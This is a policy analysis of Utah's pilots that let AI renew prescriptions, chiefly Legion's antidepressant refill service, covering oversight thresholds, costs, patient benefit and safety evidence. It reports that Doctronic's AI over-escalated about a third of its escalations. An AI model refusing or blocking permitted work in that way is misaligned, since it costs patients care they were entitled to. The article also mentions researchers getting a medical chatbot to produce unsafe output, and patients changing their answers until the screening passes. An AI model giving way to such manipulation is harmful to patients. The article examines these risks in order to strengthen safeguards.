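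The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies for a version of their product that officials can try to make fail, along with the company's own test cases. No results from such testing of Legion's service appear to be public.

### How Utah checks its other pilots

Utah has set different rules for Doctronic and for the newer pilots that let AI recommend treatment, such as Nolla Health's service for mild acne.

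| | Legion | Doctronic | Treatment pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before a prescription goes out | One clinician, first 250 requests | One physician, first 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Two independent physicians, all prescriptions in the first stage |
| Required to advance | More than 98% concordance | No percentage in the contract; the state must approve the move | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
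| Long-term monthly sample | 5–10% | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Doctronic originally had to complete only 250 prescriptions across its nearly 200 drugs before moving to the second stage, so it could have advanced with very few renewals for most of them. Now each medication group advances separately.

Whether Legion's rule is weaker than Doctronic's depends on what counts as a group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sorts the drugs in Doctronic's contract into broad classes, and most of Legion's drugs would fall into the one called "Mental Health and Brain Health," together with drugs for migraine and dementia. If those classes are the groups, Legion's 250 requests are about as demanding as Doctronic's rule. But if SSRIs, SNRIs, other antidepressants and other anxiety drugs each counted as a group, a per-group rule would require 1,000 requests before all of Legion's drugs could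 advance.

The treatment pilots have a lower concordance threshold than Legion but a better test overall. A single missed hard stop, where the AI carries on despite a danger sign that should have made it stop, keeps a company from advancing regardless of how well it handled other patients. Having two physicians judge the same cases also shows how often they disagree.

Those companies must also report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. They must then pause the AI's independent decisions and return to full human review. Utah has not announced the same rule for Legion.

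Stricter checks make sense for AI that starts treatment, since a renewal at least begins with another clinician's decision. But the potential harm matters too. Nolla's AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Missing Marcus's mania could do far more damage than prescribing the wrong acne cream, so Utah should require Legion to miss no hard stops either.

### Reporting to the state and the public

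Legion must send the state a monthly report on the number of renewals accepted and denied, the concordance rates, any complaints and any harm to patients' health. Doctronic's contract also requires observations from the company's physicians and randomly selected excerpts from the AI's work, with patients' identities removed. Under Utah's general process, officials and the company also meet monthly to review the results and decide whether the agreement needs changes.

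The public would see less. Every quarter, the Utah Office of AI Policy expects companies to publish a report or announcement containing at least:

- the pilot's current stage
- the date of each move to a new stage, with the results that justified it
- how often reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often they disagreed with each other
- a general description of the disputed cases

The third item would be especially useful for judging Legion's 98% threshold. But the office says only that it "expects" these reports, and it is unclear whether Legion's March agreement requires them. The public list also leaves out complaints, harm to patients, and separate counts of wrong approvals and needless escalations.

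By the end of the eleventh month, companies must also send the office an annual report on safety, benefits and lessons learned. If Legion's term began in March 2026, that report would be due around the same time as any extension request, when the company would still have very little data.

The office sends the legislature a public report before November 30 each year. Legion had no results in time for the 2026 deadline, so lawmakers may not see any in an annual report until late 2027. In the meantime, anyone can request unpublished records under Utah's public records law, though the state may withhold some.

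### Finding out whether patients stay well

A clinician and the AI could agree on every renewal while the patients did badly. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who keep renewing a drug without proper assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years." Denise might be well enough to come off sertraline slowly, or might have fewer side effects on another drug, so renewing the same dose could be safe and still leave her with worse treatment than she could have.

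Legion would need to follow patients for at least six months after a renewal. It should record whether their depression or anxiety returned and whether they became manic, attempted suicide, or went to an emergency room or psychiatric hospital. It should also ask about side effects and check pharmacy records for gaps in treatment. The American College of Physicians also wants evaluators to check whether an AI makes more mistakes for groups that already get poorer care.

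Legion could not rely on patients to report these outcomes. Doctronic only has to report harm from a renewal when it "becomes aware" of the harm, and a patient in a psychiatric ward may not think to tell an online refill service. People who had a bad experience may also cancel their subscriptions, so Legion would have to contact former customers too.

The results would also need a comparison group. Some patients relapse even when a psychiatrist renews their prescription, so a relapse would not prove that the AI made a mistake. Researchers could compare Legion's patients with similar people who renew the same drugs through their own doctors. Randomly assigning willing patients to one or the other would be better, because patients who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't.

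Serious outcomes would take a long time to measure even then. If 1% of patients normally went into a psychiatric hospital within six months, a group of 1,250 would have about 12 admissions. A service that raised the risk by a quarter would add about three, and an increase that small could easily be due to chance. Gaps in treatment are more common, so researchers could learn much sooner whether AI renewals prevent them.

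Utah asks companies to report benefits such as patients taking their drugs as prescribed more often and making fewer emergency room visits. But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months after Doctronic's pilot launched, says most outcome measures would come in later stages, after safety was better established. Legion should record how its patients are doing from their first request, since that information would be hard to reconstruct later.

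## Does the service solve a problem that patients have?

Legion's refill service could help people in Utah who are doing well on an antidepressant but struggle to get someone to renew it. Neither the company nor the state has estimated how many such people there are. They justify the service mainly with figures about people who get no mental health care, most of whom have no prescription to renew. Patients with a prescription can often renew it for less than Legion's $19 a month.

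### Where the 500,000 figure comes from

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its April summary of the agreement that provider shortages leave "up to 500,000 residents" without adequate behavioral health care, which covers addiction as well as mental illness. Officials argued that faster renewals would keep patients from getting worse and free clinicians to treat people with more complex needs.

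They gave no source for the 500,000, but it probably comes from a review of professional licensing by Utah's Department of Commerce. According to Utah Business' *Utah’s battle against the mental health care provider deficit*, the reviewers used federal data to estimate that 750,000 to 1 million Utahns had pressing behavioral health needs and that 530,000 of them were receiving services. That leaves 220,000 to 470,000 people without care, so "up to 500,000" is the top of the range, rounded up. The Utah Office of AI Policy omits the number from its later page about Legion and says only that many parts of the state lack providers.

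Every county in Utah has too few mental health providers, according to the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute, a research center at the University of Utah. But someone who has never seen a clinician about their depression has no prescription to renew, and Legion's AI is not allowed to diagnose them or start them on a drug.

Utah also has a shortage of care workers who don't prescribe. The National Academy for State Health Policy (NASHP) writes that meeting even the lower estimate of unmet need would take at least 2,500 more "extenders." These workers often have a certificate or an undergraduate degree, and they typically care for patients under the supervision of more senior clinicians.

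Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, told Hart that the service was critical for "hundreds of thousands of people in Utah who live in mental health shortage areas." But people in shortage areas may still get care. If every county has a shortage, then Denise lives in a shortage area, and her family doctor has been treating her for two years.

### How much clinicians' time would it free?

The service could still indirectly help people without care by giving clinicians more time to see them. The state's summary includes no estimate of how much.

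If Legion's AI handled 10,000 renewals a year, and each would otherwise have taken a clinician three minutes between appointments, it would save 500 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time clinician's year. If each renewal replaced a half-hour visit instead, it would save 5,000 hours, or two and a half full-time clinicians' years. At four half-hour visits per patient a year, clinicians could use that time to treat between 250 and 2,500 new patients. Even 2,500 is about 1% of the 220,000 people without care, which is the lower estimate.

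The saving would probably be near the bottom of that range, because many routine renewals don't involve a visit. Legion's clinicians would also spend time reviewing requests and handling escalations. Since family doctors write most antidepressant prescriptions, much of the time saved would be theirs, and they might spend it on patients with other conditions, such as diabetes.

### What the 67-day wait measures

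The jobs site Simplify lists among Legion's strengths that its refill service addresses a median 67-day wait for psychiatry, but that figure does not measure the wait for refills.

In *Low availability, long wait times, and high geographic disparity*, Sun, Correll and colleagues measured the wait for a first appointment between May and July 2022. A caller phoned psychiatrists' offices in New York, California, North Dakota, Virginia and Wyoming, posing as a prospective patient, a 33-year-old woman with depression. Of the 948 psychiatrists in the sample, 175 (18.5%) could offer her an appointment. The median wait was 67 days in person, and 43 days for psychiatrists who also offered video visits.

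The caller never asked for a renewal. The most common reason for turning her away was that the psychiatrist was not accepting new patients, which would not stop an existing patient from getting a renewal. The researchers also left out nurse practitioners and family doctors, and they called nobody in Utah.

Their results are a much better argument for Legion's ordinary clinic in Texas, which offers first appointments by video, than for the refill service. The same is true of two figures that Pennic mentioned alongside the December funding news. About 40% of Americans live in an area short of mental health professionals, and the average wait for behavioral health services is nearly seven weeks. Both figures concern people trying to get care, whereas the refill service is for people who have already had some.

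Long waits matter to a patient who has lost her psychiatrist and needs another. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* describes calls to psychiatrists listed as accepting Medicaid. In Los Angeles, only 15% of calls led to an appointment, with a median wait of 64 days. In New York City, 36% did, with a median wait of 28 days.

But a patient on a common antidepressant doesn't have to wait for a psychiatrist. Talkiatry, another online psychiatry company, advises people on waiting lists to ask their primary care doctor for medication in the meantime.

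### How often does a late renewal interrupt treatment?

Legion's argument about delay is more relevant. On Y Combinator's site, the founders write that a stable patient can still have to "wait days or weeks, book a visit, incur costs, chase the pharmacy." This does happen to some people and can interrupt their treatment. But the founders don't say how common it is, and neither do the Utah officials who expect faster renewals to prevent "avoidable mental health deterioration."

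Pharmacy records alone could not settle the question, because they might show that Denise collected her sertraline 20 days late but not why. She could have been waiting for her doctor, had spare tablets, disliked the side effects or decided she was well enough to stop. Many people stop taking antidepressants within months for reasons unrelated to paperwork. Researchers would have to compare the date the pharmacy asked for a renewal with the dates the doctor answered and the patient collected the drug.

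Legion could easily gather some of this evidence by asking each new customer how many tablets they had left, whether they had already asked their usual prescriber for a refill, and when. If most customers had two weeks' supply and hadn't asked their prescriber, Legion would be selling convenience. Utah's case would be much stronger if many had already run out.

The AI would shorten only one part of the delay, the time between a request and a decision. It wouldn't help a patient who forgot to request a refill, although a Utah pharmacist can often give her an emergency supply. MacWaters promises near-instant refills, but that speed would be limited to requests the AI can approve, since a clinician could take days to review an escalated one.

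### Who can already renew without paying?

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that the advantages of AI refills "may be overstated" and that he did not expect the service to increase access for the people most in need. He said most psychiatrists are probably "happy to refill prescriptions for free and without an appointment" for established patients. They make exceptions when they are worried about the patient or when the drug carries a meaningful risk, but Legion's AI is not supposed to handle those cases either. If Kious is right, the service would handle the renewals that are already easiest to get.

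This is one psychiatrist's impression of his colleagues, and it is weak evidence about family doctors, whose offices may be slower or may insist on a visit every year. But it is plausible, and it should worry Legion, because the company's safety rules limit the service to patients whose refills a busy doctor would approve without much thought.

The argument is weakest when the patient has nobody to ask. Suppose Denise's doctor retired in the spring and the practice closed. Her bottle still shows that a clinician prescribed the drug, but no one will answer the pharmacy's request. Legion could keep her supplied for up to six months while she looked for a new doctor, which may be the most useful thing the service could do. But one of Hart's descriptions of the rules suggests that Utah requires patients to have a current psychiatrist, in which case Legion could not help her.

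Losing insurance is a more mixed case. Denise's doctor might still renew the sertraline for free, in which case she would gain nothing from Legion. If the doctor wanted to see her first, she would have to pay full price for the visit, and Legion's $19 would be much cheaper. But she could not put off the expense for long, because she would have to see a provider within six months.

Some insured patients also have to pay for a visit before each renewal. The service could save them money and spare them an afternoon off work. But their doctor may want the visit for a good reason, such as a worrying blood pressure reading, and Legion's AI might never receive that information.

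The service does not serve people who have never been diagnosed, whose drug has stopped working, or who take lithium or an antipsychotic. These people are closer to the patients Kious meant when he spoke of those most in need of care.

### What would a renewal cost?

Hart reported in April that the subscription would cost $19 a month. Simplify gives $20, which is probably the same price rounded up. The subscription almost certainly does not include the drug, because the AI would send the prescription to the patient's pharmacy, which would charge for the tablets. Generic sertraline can cost less than the subscription.

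At $19 a month, Denise would pay $228 a year. The table compares that with her other options, assuming a renewal every 90 days and excluding the price of the drug. The $30 for an insured visit comes from Legion, which said that most of its Texas patients were paying $30 or less out of pocket in 2024.

| How Denise renews | Price | Cost of four renewals in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Her own doctor, without a visit | Free | $0 |
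| Doctronic's AI | $4 per renewal | $16 |
| An insured visit each time | $30 per visit | $120 |
| Legion's AI | $19 a month | $228 |

Legion would cost Denise $57 per renewal, about 14 times as much as Doctronic, which also covers sertraline. Legion would be cheaper only for a patient who renewed at least five drugs every month, and someone taking five psychiatric drugs is unlikely to be a simple case.

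Doctronic's price has varied. Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* lists a $4 charge, with nothing billed to insurance, but the company's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes renewals as "currently free in Utah." Doctronic's first 12 months in the state were also due to end in October 2026, so Denise could choose it only if Utah had extended the agreement.

Legion's price is high even compared with that of a service that does more. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's AI, which is allowed to start a new treatment for mild acne, costs from $4.99 a month.

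The public descriptions do not say whether Legion's subscription includes the visits that Utah requires. If it does, Legion would compare better on price. Denise would need about two visits a year. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit without insurance, so two visits and four renewals there would cost $94. Legion would still cost more than twice as much, but a psychiatric clinician might be worth the difference to some patients.

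If Legion let Denise cancel after a month and rejoin later, she could also subscribe only when she needs a renewal, and four months a year would cost her $76. A single payment of $19 might be a bargain for a patient with two tablets left and a doctor on vacation, but paying all year makes much less sense for someone who needs a decision every three months.

### What does a subscription reward?

A subscription has one safety advantage over a fee for each renewal. Doctronic charges the patient after approving a renewal, so it earns nothing from the request if it refuses. Legion would collect its $19 subscription fee either way. That fits the Utah Office of AI Policy's aim that a company should gain nothing by escalating less.

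But each escalation would still take up some of a clinician's time. At the salaries Legion advertises for nurse practitioners, 15 minutes costs about $15 to $29 before benefits, which could use up a patient's whole monthly fee. The company could avoid this loss if it could bill insurers for the clinician's time, as it does for visits in Texas, but then it might profit from escalating too often.

A subscription also rewards Legion for keeping customers. A patient who asks for a quick refill and gets a call from a clinician instead may be annoyed enough to cancel, even if the AI was right to escalate the request. Utah could check for this pressure by asking Legion to include in its monthly reports how many patients cancel after an escalation.

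Legion would also profit from customers who rarely use the service. With 90-day supplies, Denise would need no decision from the AI in eight months of the year, but she would still pay $152 for those months. If she stopped taking sertraline, she would have no reason to subscribe, and Legion would lose $228 a year, while her family doctor would lose very little.

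## What could go wrong, and what protects patients?

The most serious danger is that the AI renews a drug for someone who has become ill but whose answers don't show it. Easy renewals could also, over time, keep people on drugs they no longer need. The short list of eligible drugs, the exclusion of recently hospitalized patients and the required visit within six months should reduce these risks, but nobody can say by how much until the service opens. The closest evidence comes from trials in which people stopped taking antidepressants, and from Doctronic, whose AI has handled renewals in Utah since about the start of 2026.

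### Wrong answers

Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist who doubts that the service will reach those most in need, told Hart the screening could fail in several ways. The chatbot might not ask the right question, a patient might not recognize a side effect, or some people might give whatever answers seem likely to get them their tablets sooner. In May, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, raised a similar worry about patients who leave out part of their medical history, on purpose or not, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

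Honest mistakes are probably more common than lies. Denise might blame her age for her loss of interest in sex and report that sertraline gives her no side effects. Legion could catch many of these mistakes by asking about specific symptoms instead of "any side effects." Software can ask every patient the same questions, which a hurried doctor may not do.

Patients also have less reason to lie about these drugs than about stimulants or sedatives, which the formulary leaves out. But someone with suicidal thoughts may hide them for fear of losing the prescription or being sent to a hospital. That person might not be more honest with a doctor. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people talking to an on-screen character were more willing to disclose personal matters when they believed a computer was controlling it. The participants were not trying to get a prescription,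 though.

Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, replied to Hart that "risks exist in any remote care model," including one run entirely by people, and that no single answer is enough to get treatment. Kious partly agrees, since much of psychiatry relies on what patients report. But he also objects that a chatbot may make it easier for patients to keep changing their answers until the request is approved, which MacWaters's reply does not address.

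Marcus, the patient sleeping three hours a night, could answer honestly on Monday and have his request stopped. On Tuesday he could start again and claim to sleep eight hours. Utah requires the AI to escalate when information conflicts, but it would detect this conflict only if it compared his answers across attempts, including any he abandoned halfway. Legion has not said publicly whether the AI would do this.

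Repeated attempts are a problem even when the patient tells the truth each time. If a language model missed a particular warning sign in 5% of conversations, a patient who tried five times would have about a 23% chance of passing the screening at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. Legion could easily prevent this by blocking new requests after one raises a warning sign, until a clinician has reviewed it.

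### What a clinician would notice

Kious told Hart that when he sees patients, he also pays attention to what they leave unsaid and how they present themselves. Denise could type "fine, thanks" even on a terrible day, but in person her doctor might notice that she had lost weight, was speaking slowly or kept changing the subject when asked about work. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, questioned whether any current AI can understand the personal circumstances behind someone's medication plan.

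In its May memo on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that a text conversation does not directly replicate a clinician's ability to observe a patient's demeanor. It also acknowledged that incomplete information generally matters most in long-term care, which the pilot covers. The question there is what has changed since the last visit, and the office gave "mood stability" as an example.

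The officials argue that ordinary renewals are often no better. A covering clinician may work through a queue of renewals with little review of each patient, and telehealth companies already renew drugs for people whose earlier records they cannot see. When Denise's doctor approves a pharmacy's request between appointments, nobody observes her demeanor either. This is a fair reply, although the office admits there is little precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals.

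The case for AI renewals is less convincing for patients whose doctors use the renewal to get them into the office. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello's analysis in JAMA Health Forum, lists losing this contact as one of the main risks. An expiring prescription may be the only reason a patient sees her doctor all year, and the doctor may use the visit to check her blood pressure or arrange a cancer screening.

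Legion's six-month rule should preserve some of that contact. But as reported, it requires only that the patient see a health care provider, and it is unclear whether the visit has to cover her mental health. If an appointment about a sore knee counted, Denise could satisfy the rule without anyone asking about her depression. Utah could fix this by requiring the clinician to confirm that the patient should stay on the drug.

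### Could easy renewals keep people on drugs too long?

Kious also warned that automation could add to what he called an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry, with some patients taking drugs for longer than they need. Torous told Hart that some people benefit from long-term psychiatric medication, while others may do better on less or none. Telling them apart takes active management, which is harder if a chatbot handles the check-ins.

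The ANTLER trial, which Gemma Lewis and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021, tested what happens when patients like Denise stop taking antidepressants. The researchers recruited 478 people from 150 general practices in the United Kingdom. All had had at least two episodes of depression or had taken an antidepressant for two years or more, and all felt well enough to consider stopping. They were taking citalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline or mirtazapine, all of which were on Legion's list in April. Denise would have qualified, and the sertraline patients took the same 100-milligram dose as she does.

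The researchers randomly assigned about half the patients to stay on their drug and the rest to switch to a placebo over about two months. Neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them knew who was taking what. Within a year, 39% of those who stayed on their drug had relapsed, compared with 56% of those who switched.

For every 100 people who stopped the drug, about 17 more relapsed than would have on it. Roughly 39 would have relapsed either way, and 44 did not relapse during the year. Some of the apparent relapses may have been withdrawal symptoms, so the drug's true benefit could be somewhat smaller.

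Legion can use these results to argue that renewing a stable patient's antidepressant is a sensible default, particularly when the patient would otherwise run out and stop suddenly. Kious can point to the 44 who stayed well without the drug. Neither a doctor nor an AI can reliably predict whether Denise would be one of them, so she needs a chance to discuss the odds and decide for herself.

How she stops also matters. In December 2025, Debora Zaccoletti and colleagues combined 76 trials with more than 17,000 participants in a review in The Lancet Psychiatry. They found that tapering over more than four weeks with psychological support prevented relapse about as well as staying on the drug. Stopping abruptly or tapering faster gave worse results. Most of the trials concerned depression, so the findings are less certain for patients who take the same drugs for anxiety.

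Many patients will stop taking antidepressants if a doctor raises the subject. In REDUCE, a British trial published in 2024, Tony Kendrick and colleagues had family doctors review the treatment of long-term antidepressant users who were well enough to consider coming off. One group also received online and telephone support. Six months later, more than 40% of patients in each group had stopped, with little difference between the groups. These patients had volunteered for a trial about stopping, so the share would be lower among antidepressant users in general.

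Legion's AI cannot taper Denise off sertraline because it is not allowed to change doses. But it could ask her every six months whether she wants to discuss stopping, and refer her to a clinician if she says yes. Legion has not announced such a question, and the company would lose some subscribers by asking it. Without it, Denise might keep renewing for years because that is easiest.

ANTLER also gives a rough idea of how often the AI should find a problem. If the 39% who relapsed on their drug had done so at a steady rate, about 12% of the patients who were still well would have relapsed during each 90-day supply. Legion's customers may be healthier than ANTLER's patients, and some would recover before their next request. But the AI is supposed to escalate a request when symptoms have worsened, so if it escalated only 1% or 2% of requests, Utah should suspect that it was missing relapses.

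The state adds that interrupting treatment is also dangerous. Its memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every kind of drug and every reason for missing doses. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, but he included people who cannot afford the medicine. Neither number measures how many people would be harmed because nobody renewed their antidepressant in time.

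### What has Doctronic's pilot shown?

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its AI and a physician disagreed, and the ratings ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate." The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about things like round-the-clock availability and help in several languages.

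Fuller figures, covering the first five months, came out in May. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalated the request (280) | 193 | 87 thought the AI was too cautious |

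The AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of all requests. When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the information was unnecessary. Agreement on renewals rose from 91% to 97% when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either physician approved it.

The higher figure favors the AI because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. That extra review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but it couldn't catch a renewal the first physician had wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small.

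At Doctronic's 91% agreement rate, Legion's AI would produce about 22 disagreements in 250 renewals, and Legion can have no more than four. Legion's task should be easier, though, because its formulary leaves out drugs that need new tests. Some of Doctronic's reviewers wanted to confirm laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Legion reports agreement above 98%, it should also explain whether a reviewer who asks for more information counts as disagreeing.

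The physicians considered about a third of Doctronic's escalations unnecessary. The state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but the system may also miss more sick people, so the reviewers would need to check it again after the change.

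The biggest limitation is that human physicians were still approving every renewal about seven months after the launch, so the absence of serious incidents reflects the AI and the physicians working together. It gives little indication of what would happen if the AI sent prescriptions to pharmacies without a physician's approval, which Legion's AI could do after 250 successful requests.

Outside security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to produce unsafe output, though the Utah pilot has some separate safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

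Little of Doctronic's record applies directly to Legion. The headline figures combine antidepressants with drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, and a program that is good at spotting an overdue kidney test may not detect mania well. Legion also has different software and eligibility rules. Doctronic's pilot does show that a company can run such a service under full physician review for months without a reported disaster. Legion's first stage would work in much the same way, and is probably the safest part of its plan.

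### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. They also objected that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the message to the board amounted to "no, you don't have a say in it."

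Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, all of them physicians or physician assistants. Officials rejected the request a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision, and that they could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

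The board voted unanimously on 21 May to ratify the letter. At the same meeting, two public members explained why they had not signed it. The board also asked for a joint session with the Office of AI Policy, which took place on 18 June. There, a representative of the national Federation of State Medical Boards said that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and does not cover AI acting alone, according to the Utah Medical Board's June *Meeting Minutes* (2026). James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

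Other organizations sided with the board. Public Citizen supported a suspension, and the American College of Physicians asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. According to News From The States, Pavelle responded that Doctronic was taking part in the process as designed, with physicians involved.

The two sides were partly arguing about different stages of the pilot. Physician review is a good answer to concerns about the renewals going out in April. It does not answer the board's more basic objection that each renewal needs a clinician's judgment, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can remove most of that review.

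The Utah Office of AI Policy says it now meets regularly with an AI working group that the board has since set up, and presents new proposals to the group before approving them. The board's members can now raise concerns early, but apparently cannot veto proposals. The state also tightened Doctronic's agreement.

Legion signed its agreement in March, before the working group existed, so the group could not have reviewed the original terms. Because the launch was delayed, Utah has had time to ask for the group's advice. A psychiatrist might notice, for example, that the reported rules do not clearly exclude a patient like Ruth, who takes lithium but asks only for sertraline.

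### Has anyone tested AI on decisions like these?

There appears to be no published evaluation of Legion's system and no published trial of AI deciding whether to renew psychiatric drugs. Kious told Hart that AI refills "could be safe in principle" but he wanted more transparency and more rigorous testing before people are asked to use them. Torous said he would avoid the service for now.

Doctronic had some evidence before its launch, but it concerned a different task. In July 2025 it released a study comparing its AI with clinicians in urgent-care telehealth cases. The AI reached the same diagnosis in four out of five cases and chose a treatment plan consistent with the clinician's in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Unlike an urgent-care patient, Denise has no new complaint, and the difficulty is finding a problem she may not have noticed. Public Citizen made a broader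 criticism in its letter, writing that companies had relied on simulations, their own preprints and tests in settings unlike those where patients would use the product.

Research on suicide risk is a little more relevant to Legion. In a study published in Psychiatric Services in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the responses with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude consistently answered the safest questions and gave no direct answer to the most dangerous ones. None of the three reliably distinguished the levels of risk in between.

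Those models are well out of date, and the researchers were testing which questions chatbots would answer, not whether they could detect danger in a patient. But Legion's screening would matter most in the middle of the scale. A simple rule can easily catch "I want to kill myself," but "Everyone would manage fine without me" could be a remark about a vacation, and a patient filling in a refill request may add nothing to explain it.

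Even a good evaluation could go out of date. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep," in which a company significantly changes an AI product after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. This is a particular concern for Legion because it relies on outside suppliers for its language models, and those suppliers replace them often. If Legion switched models after the first 250 requests, the agreement rate from those requests would partly reflect a system it no longer used. Utah has not said publicly whether such a change would require another full review.
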